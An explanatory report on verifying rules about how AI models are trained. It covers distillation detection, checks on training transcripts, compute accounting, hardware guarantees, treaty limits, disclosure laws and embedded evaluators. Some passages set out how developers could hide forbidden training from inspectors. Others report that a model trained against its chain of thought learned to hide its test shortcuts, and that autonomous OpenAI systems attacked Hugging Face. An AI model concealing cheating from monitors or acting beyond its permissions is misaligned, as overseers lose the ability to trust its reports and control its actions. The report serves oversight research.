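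Odd habits in a model's written reasoning can be more distinctive. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 use unusual characters outside the basic English set. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, trained four small models on o1's outputs and found that all four picked up this habit. Compared with earlier versions of the same models, the effect was between 0.057 and 0.073, while the largest effect among the control models was 0.037.

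All four students acquired the habit without reinforcement learning. The habit shows that a model's training data included output from a model trained with reinforcement learning. That would violate a rule that traces training data back to its source, but not one that covers only the developer's own methods. The absence of the habit means very little, because developers often clean up such habits before release, as DeepSeek did with R1.

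### Descendants and copies

An outsider can more easily tell whether one model descends from another, because a fine-tuned model keeps much of its parent's arrangement of weights, while separately trained networks end up with largely unrelated ones. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test that could still link the mathematics model Llemma to its parent, Llama 2, after Llemma had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens.

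In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) distinguished a model's descendants from unrelated models without error in their benchmarks. They also correctly identified three of ten public models as relatives of Llama 2 and the other seven as unrelated. Their test classifies distilled models as unrelated because a distilled model inherits its teacher's behaviour but not its weights.

Other lineage tests need nothing from the suspect model except its answers. The test in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether the suspect agrees with its possible parent more often than with unrelated control models. The test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) also uses the parent's training data, so the parent's developer must disclose at least some of the order in which those texts were used in training.

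All these tests compare the suspect model with a possible parent. If that parent was trained with a forbidden method, a match is good evidence that the suspect model breaks the rule too. If there is no match, the inspector has ruled out only that parent. A model with no known relatives could have had any amount of reinforcement learning.

Distillation is harder to detect, particularly without an earlier version of the student. Rawat and colleagues gave the same questions to several possible teachers, measured how well the student predicted each teacher's answers, and subtracted how well an earlier version of the student predicted them. This picked out the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students they trained. It also picked out R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from it. In one test, just 32 training examples were enough for the right teacher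 to stand out. Without the comparison with the earlier version, the same measure picked out the right teacher for 29% of one teacher's students and none of the other two teachers' students.

Naming the most likely teacher is easier than deciding whether there was one. The true teacher was among the candidates in half of the test cases, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The method was right in 83% of cases involving a new student, but only 60.5% of those involving a new teacher. Identification also failed completely when the researchers had only R1's final answers without its reasoning. Many closed models show users only a summary of their reasoning, so an inspector would probably need help from the company whose model someone had copied.

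In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) trained one group of models on a teacher's reasoning and another only on correct answers, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. The test caught every distilled suspect at a significance level of 2%. This is encouraging, but the experiment used one teacher and one kind of student.

Rawat and colleagues also examined models whose training histories are disputed. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model released in March 2025, R1, released two months earlier, was by far the best match among the candidate teachers. They call such findings preliminary, partly because the candidate teachers may have learned from one another, which could make a student of one look like a student of another.

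### The accusations of 2026

Companies have made accusations of distillation without tests like these. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million more, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. On September 8, US agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*.

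The published evidence was mostly about accounts and traffic. Rawat and colleagues likewise report that companies in the industry look at request metadata, shared internet addresses and other signs in their infrastructure. Using such logs requires no base model, and they can be convincing evidence that somebody collected many answers, but they don't show what happened to the answers afterwards. Anthropic later alleged, as described in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data Through Fake Accounts*, that Chinese laboratories had forwarded customers' prompts to Claude and presented its replies as their own, which a company could do without training anything.

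Account logs also can't prove that a developer didn't train on another model's outputs. Anthropic's logs cover only Anthropic's models, and a developer that downloads R1 and runs it privately leaves no record with DeepSeek. An outside inspector would have to rely on logs kept by the accused developer's competitor.

### What a flag is worth

Even a good detector can produce mostly false accusations when few developers cheat. Suppose an agency tests 1,000 models, of which 2% break the rule, with a detector that catches 95% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of the other models. It would flag 19 violators and 49 models that followed the rule.

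| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Obeyed the rule | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 flags are correct, or about 28%. A flag would justify asking for the training records, but not a penalty. If the agency ran a second, equally accurate detector with unrelated errors on the 68 flagged models, about 88% of those flagged twice would be violators. Two detectors that both look for signs of training on a model's own outputs would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower.

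The detector looks much better at clearing models, provided it catches 95% of violators who know about it and have a strong reason to avoid it. In that case, only one of the 932 unflagged models broke the rule, so a clean result lowers the chance of a violation from 2% to about 0.1%. But researchers usually measure accuracy on models whose developers weren't hiding anything. If the detector caught only 30% of determined violators, 14 of them would be among 945 unflagged models. The chance of a violation after a clean result would then be about 1.5%, only a little below the 2% that the agency could have assumed without testing.

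## Can a training run be verified while it happens?

An inspector who gets involved before training starts can ask for much stronger evidence than a finished model provides. The developer can keep a training transcript, a record of the data, code, settings and saved intermediate models that the inspector can use to check the run. A good transcript is strong evidence of how the developer trained a particular model, but it is much harder to show that the developer didn't also train another one in secret.

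### Repeating parts of the run

The method began as a way to settle disputes over who owns a model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes how a company could prove that it had trained a model somebody else claimed. The company would show a judge all the intermediate versions of the model from training, which only the real trainer would have, and the judge could check them by redoing some of the steps in between.

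An inspector enforcing a training rule could use the same check. Before training, the developer fixes the data, their order, the code and the random numbers for the run, and gives the inspector a hash of all this. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, so the developer can't secretly revise the plan later. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, which divides the run into segments. For example, saving every 100 steps divides a run of 100,000 steps into 1,000 segments.

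After the run, the inspector picks some segments at random. For each one, a computer that the inspector trusts loads the saved model from the start of the segment, trains it on the data listed for those 100 steps, and compares the result with the next saved model. The two never match exactly, because chips introduce tiny random differences in rounding. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use this measure:

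error = (distance between the repeated result and the saved model) / (average distance that the two moved during the segment)

The inspector accepts the segment if the error stays below a set tolerance.

Suppose the developer has faked 50 of the 1,000 segments. An inspector who repeats 60 segments has about a 96% chance of finding at least one fake, and uses 6% of the original computation. If the developer has faked only three, which might be enough to hide a short stage of reinforcement learning, the chance falls to about 17%.

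*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) reports that researchers soon found ways to forge transcripts that passed the original checks.

Later designs remove some of the choices that forgers rely on. For example, a developer could claim that the finished model was the random starting point and had never been trained. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random numbers that anyone can regenerate from a short seed. A forger could also invent training data that push the model towards weights chosen in advance. This is much harder if the developer must commit to the data before the run, without knowing which weights the model will pass through.

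Choi and colleagues added a test that takes little compute, so an inspector can apply it to every segment. They found that a language model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, then gradually forgets it. If the transcript is accurate, the loss on each segment's data should drop most sharply in the model saved right after that segment.

An inspector can use the same effect to estimate how much of the listed data the developer left out. The inspector measures how much the model's predictions improved on passages outside the training data, then sets a threshold that 10% of those passages fall below. If the developer had skipped all the listed data, about 10% of the listed passages would fall below the threshold too. If only 4% do, the developer skipped at most about 40% of the listed data.

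These checks can use as little as 1.3% of the computation in the original run. Choi and colleagues tried them only on small language models, including Pythia models with up to a billion parameters, and don't claim that the checks would stop every forger. They also accept that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points. That gap could be serious, because training on fewer than 1,000 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions considerably improved a base model.

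Developers would also be reluctant to show an inspector their data and models. Shavit proposes a small cluster of chips, trusted by both sides and disconnected from the outside world. The developer would load the transcript onto the cluster, which would check the files against the earlier hashes and rerun the chosen segments. The inspector would learn only whether the run passed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call shared computing infrastructure of this kind "a tall order" between rival states.

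### What a transcript can establish about the method

Shavit lists the fraction of steps trained by reinforcement learning among the things an inspector could learn from a transcript, which contains the code and data needed to calculate it.

Transcripts suit an imitation-only rule particularly well. If the developer hands over a hash of the whole corpus before the first step, the corpus can't contain the new model's own attempts, because the model doesn't exist yet. A valid transcript would therefore rule out reinforcement learning on fresh attempts within that run, without anyone having to define where imitation ends. But the corpus could contain attempts by an earlier model. A developer who ran ten rounds of filtered imitation could produce ten valid transcripts, so the inspector would have to find out where each corpus came from.

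A looser rule, such as one that allows process-based feedback, means the inspector has to check a run in which the model produces its own training data. Shavit sees no obvious way to commit to such data beforehand. The developer could perhaps commit to the tasks, the scoring program and the random numbers at the start, then to each batch of attempts before training on it.

The inspector would then have to repeat the model's writing as well as its training. Rounding errors matter more in the writing, since one different token can change everything the model writes after it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines ways to control this randomness. Even so, a ban on all reinforcement learning would be simpler to check in a declared run than a rule that allows some kinds.

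### Cryptographic proofs

Rerunning a sample of training segments always leaves some chance of missing a fake. A cryptographic proof could in principle remove nearly all of that chance. The developer would publish hashes of the data, the code and the final weights, along with a mathematical proof that running this code on this data produces these weights. An inspector could check the proof quickly and, with the right kind of proof, without seeing the data or the model.

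Producing such a proof is the computationally demanding step, because the proof has to cover every arithmetic operation in the run. Choi and colleagues called methods of this sort "impractically slow" in 2023, and they remain far from ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms and placed cryptographic proof of training among the least mature. If a proof took a thousand times as much computation as the training itself (an invented figure), a 30-day run would need about 82 years of proving on the same chips.

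Even a free and perfect proof would cover only the runs that a developer chose to prove.

### Accounting for every chip

Shavit proposes finding the other runs by having chips keep records. Software built into each chip would briefly pause the chip's work at random moments, hash the part of the model in its memory and store the hash. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a transcript that explains each hash. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could stockpile them in secret.

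Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch a training run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere among ten million chips within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability. An agency of that size is realistic, since the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021. But by the same formula, the number of inspectors needed is inversely proportional to the size of the run, so catching a run of 10²³ operations would take about 23,000.

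Another approach, compute accounting, is to show that no forbidden training took place by accounting for nearly all the available chip time. In Scher and Thiergart's description, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors verify the register, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into work that the developer declares and work that it doesn't. For declared work, inspectors check that the models were developed as claimed and have the required properties. To rule out undeclared work, they have to account for how every known data centre is used and establish that nobody has a hidden one.

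Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days. That makes 7.2 million chip-hours, which the developer might account for as follows.

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Pretraining a new base model | 4,000,000 |
| Answering customers | 2,500,000 |
| Declared experiments | 484,000 |
| Not accounted for | 216,000 |
| Total | 7,200,000 |

The inspectors have accounted for 97% of the time, and whether the other 3% is harmless depends on the rule. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and further training of existing models above 10²³. They calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, working efficiently, take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, the 216,000 chip-hours not accounted for would be enough for about 7.7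 × 10²³ operations, which is below the limit for a new training run but above the limit for further training of an existing model.

So the accounts are good enough to rule out the training of a forbidden new model that month, but the unaccounted hours could include almost eight times the permitted amount of further training. To rule that out too, the inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6% of the time. Verifying a complete ban on reinforcement learning would strictly require accounting for every hour.

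The gap also adds up across months, because a developer could save a half-trained model at the end of one month and continue training it with the next month's missing hours. After two months at 97%, the accounts would no longer rule out a forbidden new model either.

A developer might also overstate its hours, for example by reporting 4 million chip-hours for pretraining that needed only 3.8 million and using the difference for something else. Repeating a few segments would confirm that the pretraining was real, but inspectors would also have to estimate how fast it should have run. Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate among the open technical problems. In this example, a 5% error in the estimate would hide another 200,000 chip-hours, about as much as the unexplained remainder.

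### Reinforcement learning resembles ordinary use

The largest difficulty in verifying a ban on reinforcement learning is distinguishing training from answering customers. Writing a code fix for a training exercise takes the same operations on the same chips as writing one for a customer, and the script that scores the fix can run on an ordinary computer elsewhere.

An especially small share of the computation in filtered imitation looks like training. As a rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating one. If a model writes 64 attempts at each task and the developer fine-tunes it on the best one, generation makes up about 96% of the computation (64 of every 67 units). Methods that train on every attempt use a larger share of their computation for training, but they still have to generate all the attempts.

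If 5% of the supposed customer traffic were really practice, the inspectors would have counted 125,000 chip-hours of practice as explained. They could repeat a sample of the requests and confirm that the declared model wrote the answers. But they couldn't learn from this who had sent the requests, or whether anyone later trained on the best answers.

Most methods for telling what a chip is doing draw a cruder distinction. Ansari cites software that recognises AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. That result came from data centres whose operators weren't trying to fool the software, and nobody had systematically tested it against operators who were. Power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, let alone a conversation with a customer from a practice attempt.

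Scher and Thiergart regard limits on the connections between chips as especially promising. For example, each group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but only slow links to the rest of the data centre. A slow link can easily carry text, but not the updates that chips exchange in ordinary training, which are far too large.

This would work better against pretraining than against reinforcement learning, because chips that only generate attempts need little more than a slow link. They do need regular copies of the updated model, but Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of stored weights stay the same from one step to the next, which suggests that a developer could send only the changes. For a model with 100 billion two-byte weights, that would reduce a 200-gigabyte transfer to about two gigabytes plus a list of which weights had changed.

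Shavit's hashes could be more useful here, because if a chip is only serving customers, the weights in its memory should always match an approved model. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes the weights after every batch of attempts, so a random snapshot would probably expose it. In filtered imitation, however, the weights can stay fixed for an entire round while the model writes thousands of attempts. Snapshots would then match the approved model except during the short fine-tuning stage.

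That stage can require extremely little computation. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter student on 800,000 samples from R1. If a sample averages 5,000 tokens, one pass through the data takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Sixteen H100s could do that in about 13 hours at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume. A rule based on tracing data back to its source would forbid this run, but the run is about a thirteenth of the size at which their treaty would begin to monitor training.

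Baker and colleagues analyze only uses of thousands of chips over several months. Much of what a rule on training methods forbids would be too small for their analysis to cover.

### Six layers of verification

Since any one method might fail, Baker and colleagues propose six that are largely independent. Three use equipment:

- security features inside AI chips, which could log what the chips do
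- network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange and compare them with the declared work
- sensors for quantities such as power, whose readings inspectors can compare with the total of the declared work

The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. That seems optimistic for a rule about training methods, at least for the sensors, though the layers that rely on people may be relatively stronger. An engineer who writes a program to score a model's attempts knows she is setting up reinforcement learning, even if the chips' power use would look the same for permitted work. But a small fine-tuning project might need only two or three people, and the fewer people a project needs, the easier it is to choose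 loyal ones. Baker and colleagues likewise say the value of whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay.

The most ambitious hardware proposal is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each AI chip sits inside a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can issue signed statements about the work without revealing the details. For example, several thousand guarantee processors could together certify that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the secret key that makes the statements trustworthy.

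Petrie and colleagues list verifying "architectures and training techniques" among the possible uses. They also suggest that the processors could block risky kinds of training above a low limit on computation. In principle, this is what a rule on training methods requires. A processor that can follow data from one chip to another might detect that a model's answers had been reused as training examples, but its designers would first have to define which examples count.

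The hardware would also have to be almost impossible to compromise. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that breaking a rule about large-scale development would take many compromised chips, whereas a few would be enough to break a rule about fine-tuning. They suggest thoroughly testing perhaps one in a thousand finished devices. Testers would then have a 63% chance of picking at least one compromised device if a manufacturer slipped 1,000 into the supply, but a 1% chance if it slipped in ten.

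None of this equipment is ready for use between states that distrust each other, and some methods need much more work than others.

| Method | State of development | Estimated time to build |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Other fields already use them | Little preparation, according to Baker and colleagues |
| Visits to data centres to count chips | Needs only access | Could begin immediately, according to Scher and Thiergart |
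| Repeating segments of a run | Works on small language models | No firm estimate; shared trusted clusters don't exist yet |
| Guarantee processors added to existing chips | Design | Less than two years for one version, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Metering inside the chip, and cryptographic proof of training | Among the least mature mechanisms | 18 months to four years of research, then about four years to spread, according to Ansari |

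The estimate of less than two years dates from November 2024. In April 2026, Ansari still classed such designs as needing research and development.

### What the proposed treaty restricts

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute build their treaty mainly around computation. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use computation as a substitute. The limit is 10²⁴ operations, somewhat below the total of about 3 × 10²⁴ that DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility under inspection. Inspectors wouldn't usually need to know whether a run was imitation or reinforcement learning, because the treaty counts both towards its limits.

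As training methods improve, the same limit on computation allows more capable AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls to a third every year. After five years at that rate, a developer could match what now takes 10²⁴ operations with about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the 10²² threshold where monitoring starts.

The treaty therefore also restricts research, including work on better training methods for general-purpose AI and on training spread over many locations. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, which they think is few enough to monitor this way. A ban on research is harder to check than a ban on large machines, and they acknowledge that a few people with ordinary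 computers could work on a new approach unnoticed.

The treaty contains something close to a method rule. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations may use only techniques on an approved list, which an international technical body would maintain. Before such a run, the developer would have to hand over all the training code and allow supervised access to all the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The draft doesn't specify which techniques go on the list, so the technical body could leave out reinforcement learning on outcomes.

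This seems a sensible place for a method rule. Inspectors monitoring a run can check its method by examining the code and data, and the limits on computation and chips are meant to prevent large unmonitored runs. Below 10²² operations, though, the treaty requires neither approval nor monitoring, and nothing restricts developers to the approved list.

Clusters of up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, also stay outside the declared facilities. By Scher and colleagues' own figures, one such cluster would take about two years to reach the limit for a new model, but only about 73 days to reach the limit of 10²³ for further training of an existing one. A developer who ignored the limit could keep going. Reinforcement learning would probably use the chips less efficiently and take longer, but a developer could still do a substantial amount of it on unregistered hardware.

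A developer could also link many small clusters over the internet. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) used a simulation based on published experiments and found that such a network could exceed the treaty's limit for a new model even if every cluster was too small to require registration. Rahman focused on pretraining because it is harder to distribute than fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

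Rahman thinks that capping internet speeds or monitoring traffic would probably not stop developers from training models over the internet. More useful measures include a registry of individual chips, limits on the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters, whistleblower programmes and inspections of suspected sites. A registry is particularly effective against pretraining over the internet, which wastes so much computing power that the developer needs many more chips than usual. A developer who only wants to give an existing model some forbidden reinforcement learning needs far fewer chips, so a registry would reveal fewer missing ones.

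## What can disclosure, auditors and law establish?

A developer can vouch for how it trained a model only if it knows what happened during training. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each reported accidentally breaking a rule about training methods. Those reports are good evidence of how well developers know their own training runs.

The rule concerns a model's chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning that monitors check for signs of cheating. If the program that scores the model's attempts can also read this reasoning, training may teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning while still cheating. Developers therefore try to give the scoring program only the answer. Like a rule that allows only some kinds of reinforcement learning, this rule restricts which signals may shape a model. The companies had full access to their own code and data, so they should have found the rule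 easier to enforce than an outside regulator would.

### Breaches that nobody intended

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. An example of a shortcut is printing the total that the shop's test expects.

The run was small and not part of any released model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the scorer, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which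 suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the run by how often the model admitted to cheating would have thought the model was improving. Outsiders had nothing to examine, because Google didn't release the model.

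Anthropic's error affected released models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that the scoring program had seen Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an article by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that the same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It therefore went unnoticed through the training of at least two models before Mythos.

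A similar error had happened before, when a separate bug exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. For Opus 4, Anthropic seems not to have decided whether to keep the reasoning out of training. Redwood Research credits both METR and Anthropic with clarifying this, so outside reviewers can help when a company gives them access.

Redwood Research estimates that someone inside the company should have needed only a few person-hours to notice the larger error, and that reading 100 random inputs to the scoring program would probably have been enough. If 8% of the inputs contained reasoning, a random sample of 100 would have a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one of them. For an error that affects 0.01% of inputs, that chance falls to 1%, and an inspector would have to read about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of finding an affected one.

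A computer can do this check better by changing the reasoning in a recorded attempt, leaving everything else alone, and running the scoring program again. If the score changes by more than its usual random variation, the program must be reading the reasoning. An outside inspector would need the scoring code and a sample of training attempts to do the same.

Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that in some training of recent OpenAI models, the language models that assigned scores could read the reasoning of the model being trained. OpenAI discovered this breach itself when it built an automatic detector and ran it on past training runs.

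Before that, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake, because OpenAI's models openly described their intentions to misbehave and people at OpenAI were said to be working hard to keep the reasoning out of training. Both were sensible evidence, but the conclusion was wrong for at least some recent models. An inspector who relied on a finished model's behaviour and the word of sincere staff could likewise wrongly conclude that a developer had obeyed a ban on some form of reinforcement learning.

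A company is unlikely to set up a reinforcement-learning programme by accident, but it could much more easily break one of the finer rules that way. For example, a programmer who scores the shop model's steps might see the test results in a log file, or someone might save the model's own repairs in the folder meant for human ones. Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's errors arose because many groups were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. When many groups each have to apply a rule correctly, at least one will probably get it wrong, even in a company that means to obey it.

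### What developers have to publish

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, following a template from the European Commission's AI Office. The template covers data from all stages of training. Developers must list the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text, and state whether they used AI-generated data.

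The summary's question about generated data is the most useful one for an imitation-only rule, since a truthful answer would reveal distillation. But the summary is too coarse to establish much else, because it lists sources rather than documents and reports quantities in broad ranges. A developer that ran ten rounds of filtered imitation could truthfully report using data from its own models without disclosing how many rounds it ran or what it used to select the data.

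The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation that describes their training methods, and to give it to the AI Office on request. This is closer to what a method rule needs, because it would let a regulator establish that a developer had declared a method and hold the developer to it later. Readers of the public summary can't check it against the data, so they can only look for contradictions, such as a model that reproduces text from a source its developer didn't list.

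Voluntary disclosure has a similar limit. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a scoring exercise by the Stanford research centre CRFM, records that OpenAI collects public web pages with a crawler called GPTBot and lets website owners opt out. A website owner can check server logs to see whether GPTBot visited, but can't tell whether the pages ended up in a training corpus.

Companies are also unlikely to publish much more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives training information as an example of material too commercially sensitive to publish. Anthropic's solution is to show it to outside evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions.

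### The auditors due by December 31

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The Accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies have since agreed to some, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

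None of these commitments mentions training methods. An auditor might count the separation between scoring programs and written reasoning as a technical safety control and ask to see the code. Whether the company has to show it presumably depends on its contract with the auditor. Stan also notes that the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

These auditors could first support the claim that a company has a written standard. To say that the company followed it, they would need access to training runs, which some companies have begun to give to a different group of outsiders.

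### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

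Anthropic announced the first of its arrangements in September. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says evaluators will be able to watch models during training, follow the decisions behind them, and talk to staff. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. There is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and Anthropic itself says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially.

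Six METR employees now also work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce describes its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

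| Evaluator at OpenAI | Subject | Access or length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether training encouraged it | Six people for four months, with selected intermediate models, training data and records of changes to training |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Samples of intermediate models, training attempts and monitoring records |
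| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Analysis of the models' internal workings |

None of them checks a rule about training methods, but parts of their work come close. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence. The first is that training didn't give the model an incentive to subvert its developers. To check that, evaluators have to find out what the training rewarded. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) bases many of its principles on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries, and proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer. Under a rule about training methods, such a claim might be that no test result influenced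 any score in a given run.

With METR's access at OpenAI, an evaluator could check much of such a claim. The training attempts and their scores show whether the score follows the final result or a person's opinion of each step. With the scoring code as well, the evaluator could repeat the automatic test for exposed reasoning. These checks could support the claim that the developer probably followed the rule in that run.

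The agreement covers the largest reinforcement-learning run, so evidence gathered under it would establish little about other runs. The least compute-intensive way to break an imitation-only rule may be a fine-tuning job that uses sixteen chips for less than a day. To show that no other run had broken the rule, an evaluator would need an account of the whole company's chip use and would want to know about any unlisted projects.

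The present terms make that difficult. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

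Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned a training run that OpenAI hadn't declared, Apollo would have to find the run in records it may not be able to access, or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe its working conditions an essential part of the agreement. The right is valuable because it lets readers tell whether Apollo found no problem or was prevented from checking. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the restrictions might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite answer even on its main questions.

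OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of that, but welcomes it because OpenAI started it voluntarily. A regulator could not rely on such a programme to enforce a cap, because the company chooses the evaluators, agrees on which runs they see, and can presumably decline to renew it.

### Employees who report a breach

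An engineer who knows of a forbidden training run could report it to the authorities instead. Whether the law protects her depends largely on whether the run is illegal. Whistleblower laws generally cover reports of lawbreaking or serious danger, so they may not protect her if the company has only broken a voluntary promise not to use a training method.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. But it covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who builds training tasks may not qualify. The Act also forbids large developers from making materially false statements about whether they comply with their own published safety frameworks. If a company wrote a training rule into its framework and then lied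 about following it, a covered employee who reported the lie should be protected.

The EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the Act. These protections could cover an employee who reports that her company gave the AI Office a false account of its training methods, though using reinforcement learning would not itself be a violation.

A credible report from an engineer can prove a breach, especially if it identifies which files to look for. A lack of reports is weaker evidence of compliance, particularly for a small project. Suppose each person who knows about a secret run has a 20% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 99% if 20 people know, but 36% if only two do.

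Even a large and honest staff can't report a breach that nobody has noticed. The engineers who built Anthropic's training tasks could not report the error while it went undetected, and legal protection would not have revealed it sooner.
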